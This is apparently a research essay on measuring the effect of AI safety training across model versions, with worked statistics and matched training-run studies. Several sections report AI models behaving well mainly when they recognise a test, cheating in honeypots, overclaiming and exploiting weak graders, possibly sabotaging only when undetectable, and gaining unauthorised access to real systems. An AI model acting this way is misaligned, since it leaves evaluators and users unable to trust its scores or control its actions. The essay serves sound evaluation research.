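Adding capability as a control leaves delta undefined. With two models, capability and safety training each take two values, one for each version, so each is an exact linear function of the other. No variation in training remains at equal capability, so v is zero and the medium coefficient doesn't exist. The long R-squared can't exceed the medium one, so D is also zero, and the formula for delta becomes zero divided by zero.

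Running more scenarios doesn't help, because it only makes the two averages more precise. Adding Opus 5.5 as a third model doesn't help either. A regression with a constant, safety training and one control has three coefficients, so it fits any three models perfectly and leaves no variation for an unrecorded factor to explain. The calculation needs at least four models with one control, and one more model for each additional control. Even then, the result would be mostly noise, as in the ranking of five models by safety training.

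### How large the other changes would have to be

A reader can still write the observed change as a sum:

observed change = safety-training effect + effect of everything else

The first term is the change that would result if the developer gave the old version the new safety training and changed nothing else. The second is the further change that would result if the developer then made all the other changes. The two terms add up exactly to the difference between the versions, even if the effect of training depends on capability.

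From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the rate changed by 3.1 − 39 = −35.9 percentage points. If the safety training had no effect, everything else must have lowered the rate by 35.9 points. If the training raised the rate by 5 points, everything else must have lowered it by 40.9. A reversed effect always requires larger other changes than a zero effect does. Masten and Poirier found that, measured by delta, a reversal can require less confounding than a zero effect, but that can't happen here.

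The reader then has to decide how much the other changes could plausibly have lowered the rate. If they lowered it by at most 20 points, safety training lowered it by at least 15.9 points, but if they could have lowered it by 40, the reader can't tell whether the training helped. In the comparison with Opus 5.5, an effect of a quarter of a point from other changes would be enough to reverse the result.

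This is a magnitude limit like Masten and Poirier's, but there are no recorded controls on which to base its value. Evidence for a limit has to come from experiments that change one factor at a time, such as evaluation awareness.

### A better score with worse behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In this invented example, both versions of a model behave well when they recognise a test, and the new version recognises many more tests.

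| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour in recognised tests | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour in unrecognised tests | 20% | 30% |
| Misbehaviour in all tests | 16.4% | 4.8% |

The overall rates are weighted averages: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4% for the old version and 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% for the new one. A system card with only the last row would show misbehaviour falling by more than two thirds. But in real use there is usually no test to recognise. If the unrecognised tests resemble real use, misbehaviour in real use has risen from 20% to 30%.

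The sum from the previous section separates the two changes. With recognition still at 20%, the new version's behaviour would give a rate of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 30 = 24.4%, which is 8 points worse than before. Raising recognition to 90% then lowers the rate by 19.6 points, for a total change of −11.6 points. In the opposite order, recognition contributes −12.6 points and behaviour +1.0. The change in behaviour is harmful either way, but its size depends heavily on the order, so an analyst should state the order used.

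A useful report needs to give each version's misbehaviour rate separately for recognised and unrecognised tests, because the recognition rates alone would not show which version misbehaves more in unrecognised tests. Given the overall rates and the shares recognised, the old version could misbehave in at most 16.4% / 0.8 = 20.5% of unrecognised tests, while the new version could misbehave in anywhere from 0 to 4.8% / 0.1 = 48%. The new version is certain to be worse in unrecognised tests only if it misbehaves in fewer than about 3% of the tests it recognises.

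A real experiment partly resembles this example. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Fable in a honeypot, a scenario that offers a tempting chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated less under both conditions, by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.

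The post's other results are further reason for caution. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The post describes these results as very tentative. The main comparison used one environment, and Fable 5.2 may have recognised some tests even without the added line. Still, the 27-point drop shows that one sentence about testing can change a score by about as much as the gap between versions.

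### Confounder, consequence or fault in the test

Suppose the new version in the invented example recognises more tests because it is more capable, not because of its safety training. The higher recognition rate is then one of the other changes between the versions, like a confounder in a larger panel. A researcher estimating the effect of safety training should hold recognition fixed, and would find that misbehaviour rose by 8 points at the old recognition rate.

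But training can itself raise evaluation awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). The team had removed all the training examples that showed evaluation awareness, but it still rose during the run. The speaker expects this to happen by default in modern models trained with reinforcement learning.

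In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed two sizes of the open model Olmo 3 through training. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example responses, the share of responses with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the larger one. That stage teaches general helpfulness as well as safety, so the rise is weaker evidence about safety training.

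If safety training caused the higher recognition rate, the usual rule is not to control for it. The training's full effect on the score in the invented example would then be −11.6 points, assuming nothing else changed. That figure is correct, but few people want to know it, because the part of the improvement that depends on recognising a test disappears in real use. This makes the score a faulty measure of safety, much like one that rewards an agent for refusing everything. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes reviewers who were uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, partly because honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them as artificial.

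The remedy is to change the outcome to behaviour in settings that the model doesn't take for tests. Discarding the tests that each version recognises can mislead, because it leaves the two versions with different tests. In the example, the new version fails to recognise only 10% of the tests, and these may be unusually tempting. Suppose the old version also misbehaved in 30% of that group, and in 18.6% of the other tests it failed to recognise. Its average over all unrecognised tests would still be 20%, as in the table, but the two versions would misbehave equally often on the tests that neither recognises. A fair comparison therefore uses the same scenarios for both versions.

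Believing that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, so in such a test greater awareness of being tested could make its score worse than its behaviour in real use. The incidents can't establish this, because they include no comparison with models that believed the systems were real.

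### How the UK AI Security Institute measures awareness

All of these calculations depend on knowing which tests a model recognised. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tries to find this out. They studied Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's actions.

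The first measure is unprompted awareness. A language model searches the assistant's reasoning and responses for any mention of a possible test, and people review the transcripts it flags. The second is prompted awareness, the ability to recognize a test when asked. The researchers either show a model two transcripts and ask which is more likely to come from a test, or load one transcript and ask afterwards whether it came from a test. The real transcripts came from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant.

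Across all the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use, by 2 or 3 percentage points in some settings. An adjustment for awareness could therefore change direction depending on whether the analyst measured awareness by how often a model mentioned a test or by how well it identified one when asked.

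Souly and colleagues also distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, from suspicion caused by the task itself. On ordinary programming tasks, the simulation was realistic enough that the best model identified the test transcript only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were unusually high. The researchers think some of this suspicion may be unavoidable.

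The rate at which the assistant mentioned a test depends on how attempts are counted. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so after such a mention. Counting only the final attempt therefore gives a lower rate than averaging over all attempts, so the researchers kept these figures separate. Models that mentioned a test also didn't necessarily believe they were in one, since they often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

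Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. This is some evidence of good behaviour, though they caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection. The study can't show how awareness of being tested affects sabotage, because the rate was zero whether or not a model mentioned a test. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so the comparison with the Claude models is uneven.

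### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of being tested in six open models, using a probe, a simple formula that reads a signal from a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the probe's signal and what a model wrote never exceeded 0.19. The probe may partly detect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversation, so a signal doesn't prove that the model has concluded anything about being tested.

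If models often recognise a test without saying so, splitting the tests by whether the model mentions being tested can hide a reversal. Suppose both versions in the invented example mention only half of the tests they recognise. Among tests without a mention, the old version's misbehaviour rate is (0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 20) / 0.9 = 18%, and the new version's is (0.45 × 2 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.55 = 7.1%. The new version's rate is lower because it did recognise most of these tests. The analyst would conclude that behaviour had improved even in unrecognised tests, when it had worsened from 20% to 30%.

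*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains Anthropic's method behind the last row of the earlier table. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

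### What the awareness figures imply for the sandbox result

The reasoning from the invented example limits how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 could be due to test awareness. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never misbehaved in those, its misbehaviour rate in the remaining 57% would be 3.1% / 0.57, or 5.4%, which is still far below Mythos 5's 39%.

Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 92% of the scenarios for its rate in unrecognised scenarios to be as high as 39%. This assumes that Mythos 5 behaved no worse in scenarios it recognised than in the others, so that its rate in unrecognised scenarios was at least 39%. If Mythos 5 behaved worse in scenarios it recognised, as models may in some security tests, the required share could be lower.

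However, the 43% figure comes from a different set of scenarios, and recognition can be much more common in other tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model had recognised 96% of the sandbox scenarios, its rate in the remaining 4% could be as high as 3.1 / 0.04, or 78%, and the published figures would no longer rule out a reversal. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, so 96% is probably too high to use here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

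## Training runs that differ only in their safety data

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training two models from the same starting point and changing only the safety data. The models then have the same size, architecture and unpublished details, so these can't explain a difference in their scores. Researchers have made several comparisons of this kind, or close to it, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

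### One model before and after safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed Qwen-32B-Instruct through two stages of training. Other researchers had already completed the first stage, which taught the model to reason step by step and produced s1.1-32B. In the second, Huang and colleagues trained copies of s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while the examples in SafeChain contain long reasoning.

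The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic judge. Reasoning accuracy is the average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Stage | Harmful score | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.7 | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 63.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5% |
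| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3% |

Safety training lowered the harmful score by 59.6 points with one dataset and 29.6 points with the other. It also lowered reasoning accuracy, by 30.9 and 7.1 points respectively. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax.

Reasoning training raised the harmful score by 43.7 points, and safety training lowered it by 29.6. A reader who saw only the first and last rows, as if they were two successive releases, would see the score rise from 16.7 to 30.8, and the added safety training would seem to have done harm. Omitting reasoning training from the comparison therefore reverses the sign of the estimated safety-training effect.

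Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on the same base. DirectRefusal lowered their harmful scores from 50.7 to 6.3 and from 29.5 to 1.2. SafeChain lowered the first model's score to 42.1 but raised the second's to 30.5, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

These six DirectRefusal results, three before safety training and three after, also show how controlling for capability can mislead. The following calculation is new. The models with safety training have harmful scores 44.1 points lower on average. If the regression also includes each model's accuracy on GPQA, a science benchmark, the coefficient on safety training becomes +3.1, as if the training had made the models slightly more harmful. Safety training lowered GPQA accuracy by 17.7 points on average, and more accurate models tended to be more harmful, so the regression attributes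 the whole improvement to the lower accuracy. Six models are too few for a reliable regression, but a larger sample would not correct this mistake.

Controlling for accuracy *before* safety training leaves the coefficient at −44.1, because each model and its safety-trained copy have the same accuracy at that point. Delta is also undefined, because the control is uncorrelated with safety training, so selection on recorded factors is zero and the formula divides by zero. Delta is useful only for panels where the recorded factors and safety training are correlated.

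### Safer data from the start

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the data that models learn from before any safety training. They rated the harmfulness of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and rewrote moderately harmful passages to add context and explain the dangers. They turned the worst passages into moral lessons and into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. They also inserted a special marker into harmful text so that a model could learn to recognise such text. All their models had 1.7 billion parameters and the same main training settings.

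| When the researchers tested the models | Attack success, ordinary data | Attack success, safety-focused data |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | near zero | near zero |
| After further training on school mathematics | 38.8% | 8.4% |

Someone who tested the models only at the second stage would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference, because safety tuning had brought every model close to zero. The difference came back after training on harmless mathematics problems.

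The match isn't exact, because the models that had seen the marker in pretraining also saw it in a small part of their instruction data. But these later examples probably don't explain the gap. When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when pretraining had also included it.

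Maini and colleagues also added the other changes one at a time, again testing after the mathematics training. Using only the safest text raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Attack success then fell to 33.6% when they added the rewritten passages, to 25.1% when they added the refusals and to 20.0% when they added the moral lessons. They think the initial rise occurred because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a rise of 5 points could also be due to chance in a single training run.

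### How much two runs of one recipe differ

A model starts training from random numbers and sees its data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for safety. They took 25 sets of pretraining data and, for each set, three 1-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs. They then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

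Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Its vulnerability to a prompt is the share of coherent responses that didn't refuse. Chang and colleagues correlated the vulnerabilities of two models across all prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the researchers divided each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's results are.

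Models that differed only in the order of the later training examples had an average correlation of 0.984. The average fell to 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, for runs on different data. Reusing the same random seed made little difference. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the average correlation among the original and repeated models was only 0.844, because tiny differences in computation had grown during training.

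These correlations describe *which* prompts break a model. A safety score usually depends on how many do, and the pretraining data mattered more for that. Average vulnerability had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs on the same data, and 2.1 between repeats of the later training. Comparing two datasets using one model from each reversed the order given by the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases, but in only 0.6% when the datasets were at least 8 points apart.

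The same figures give a rough idea of how large a difference must be for one run of each kind to be enough. The standard error of a single model's average is 3.44 points, so the difference between two separately pretrained models has a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. The difference would need to be at least about 9.5 points to be statistically significant. If both models come from the same pretraining run, and that run affects them equally, the threshold falls to about 6 points.

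This rough standard uses figures from other models and tests. The large effects in both earlier experiments meet it, but the 5-point rise that Maini and colleagues found after keeping only the safest text does not.

### Replacing the safety data

Chang and colleagues also replaced all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets, including the same number of refusals of harmful requests. They left the other 755,338 examples unchanged.

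Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that the vulnerability patterns of two models from one pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811 when their safety data differed, which would have meant that the run mattered more than the safety data. They also committed to limiting their claims about runs to models with the same safety data if the correlation was 0.788 or lower. The correlation was 0.558, so changing the safety data had altered the pattern of vulnerability more than changing the run did.

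The large change appeared for only one of the two sources of prompts. On prompts from WildJailbreak the correlation was 0.390, but on human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench it was 0.821, higher than the 0.773 between separate runs with the original safety data. The original data had included training prompts from WildJailbreak, so the large change may reflect preparation for one kind of test. Chang and colleagues split the prompts by source after seeing the results.

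Average vulnerability fell from 49% to 25%, although a rise had been expected. This 24-point drop is far larger than chance differences between runs would produce. But the automatic judge often missed refusals, and correcting for this could remove most of the drop. In a check against human labels across all 25 datasets, only about 53% of the responses that the judge counted as non-refusals really were, which lowers the 49% to about 26%. A similar check with the new safety data found 76%, which lowers the 25% to about 19%. The corrected drop would be only about 7 points.

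This correction is uncertain. Ten labelled responses from this experiment's own dataset suggest a starting figure closer to 37%, which would make the drop about 18 points.

Chang and colleagues did not correct the averages in this experiment themselves.

### Signs that survive a second judge

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested whether their conclusions depended on the judge. To build multilingual safety data, they replaced the harmful words in prompts with blanks, translated the resulting templates, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. They then trained several open models in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

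One outcome was over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. A second judge from a different model family rescored a sample of the responses. The table gives the change in over-refusal at each stage, in percentage points, for two models and two sets of prompts.

| Model and prompts | First stage, main judge | First stage, second judge | Second stage, main judge | Second stage, second judge |
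|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, HarmBench | +0.2 | +2.9 | −5.8 | −11.1 |
| Apertus-8B, WildGuard | −0.8 | −0.6 | −6.7 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | +7.1 | +5.3 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | −1.8 | −1.6 | −4.2 | −6.6 |

All eight changes kept their sign under each judge. Some results for attack success were less stable. On HarmBench, attacks on the original Apertus model succeeded 4.1 points more often in translation than in English under the main judge, but 1.6 points less often under another judge.

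Some of the eight signs might change in another training run, because Neuwinger and colleagues used a single random seed. Three of the changes are smaller than 2 points when scored by the main judge. When Chang and colleagues repeated the later training in their experiment, the refusal rate on harmless prompts varied by about that much (a standard deviation of 1.9 points).

### What matched runs leave open

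Matched runs remove confounding by size, release date, developer and pretraining data, but safety data can differ from other data in ways unrelated to safety. Training on DirectRefusal teaches a model to reason briefly as well as to refuse, which may be why it reduced reasoning accuracy so much more than training on SafeChain did. A control run with equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate the two effects.

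Before-and-after comparisons can also mix the effect of safety examples with the effect of other training data. In the first stage of Neuwinger and colleagues' training, general instructions made up 73.5% of the training signal. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 67.9%, and they suspect that the quality of these instructions may be partly responsible. The right comparison would be with a model trained on the same general instructions without the safety examples.

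The tests can also favour one side:

- Huang and colleagues built DirectRefusal from the same collection that supplied their test questions. The questions themselves were new to the models, but the style was probably familiar.
- Safety experts who reviewed Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the measured over-refusal may be reasonable caution.
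- Chang and colleagues found that the prompts most effective against one model were about 7% less effective against another run of the same recipe. If testers collect attacks that work on an old model, a new one can look safer without having improved.

Finally, an effect in a small open model may not carry over to a frontier model. Chang and colleagues' largest models had 1 billion parameters, and none of these experiments did the safety training with reinforcement learning, which leading developers rely on heavily.

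### Checking delta against matched runs

Training runs that differ only in their safety data could show whether Oster's delta gives sensible results for safety training. Oster tested her method against known effects in wage data and against outside evidence on children's health, but nobody seems to have published such a test for AI safety training. The test would have three steps.

1. Collect a panel of released models and calculate the range of effects that fit a delta between 0 and 1. Use controls that safety training cannot have changed, and state the long R-squared and the magnitude limit.
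2. Take several base models from the panel. Train one copy of each on safety data and another on an equal amount of harmless data, then give all of them the test used for the panel. The average difference is the benchmark.
3. See whether the range contains the benchmark, and calculate the delta that would produce it.

In the invented Panel B, the medium coefficient is 0.30. If delta is between 0 and 1 and the bias is at most twice the estimate, the effect lies between 0.12 and 0.30. An estimate of 0.20 from matched runs would fall inside this range and imply a delta of 0.59, while an estimate of −0.05 would fall outside it and imply a delta of 1.44. Noise in the matched runs could leave it unclear whether delta lies between 0 and 1. For example, a benchmark of 0.20 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.32 is compatible with any delta from −0.11 to 1.15.

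The analyst should fix the range before seeing the benchmark, as Chang and colleagues did with their prediction, and should repeat the comparison with several safety tests. A very wide range would contain almost any benchmark, so its width matters as much as whether it contains this one. The safety training must also be comparable in the released models and the training runs. If the released models had much more of it, or a different kind, the benchmark might fall outside the range only because the true effects differ.

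The matched runs needn't take much computing. Training and testing one of Chang and colleagues' models after pretraining took about 32 hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip. Two versions of each of three base models, six in all, would take about 190 hours. If runs varied by a similar amount, the benchmark would have a margin of error of roughly 3.4 points.
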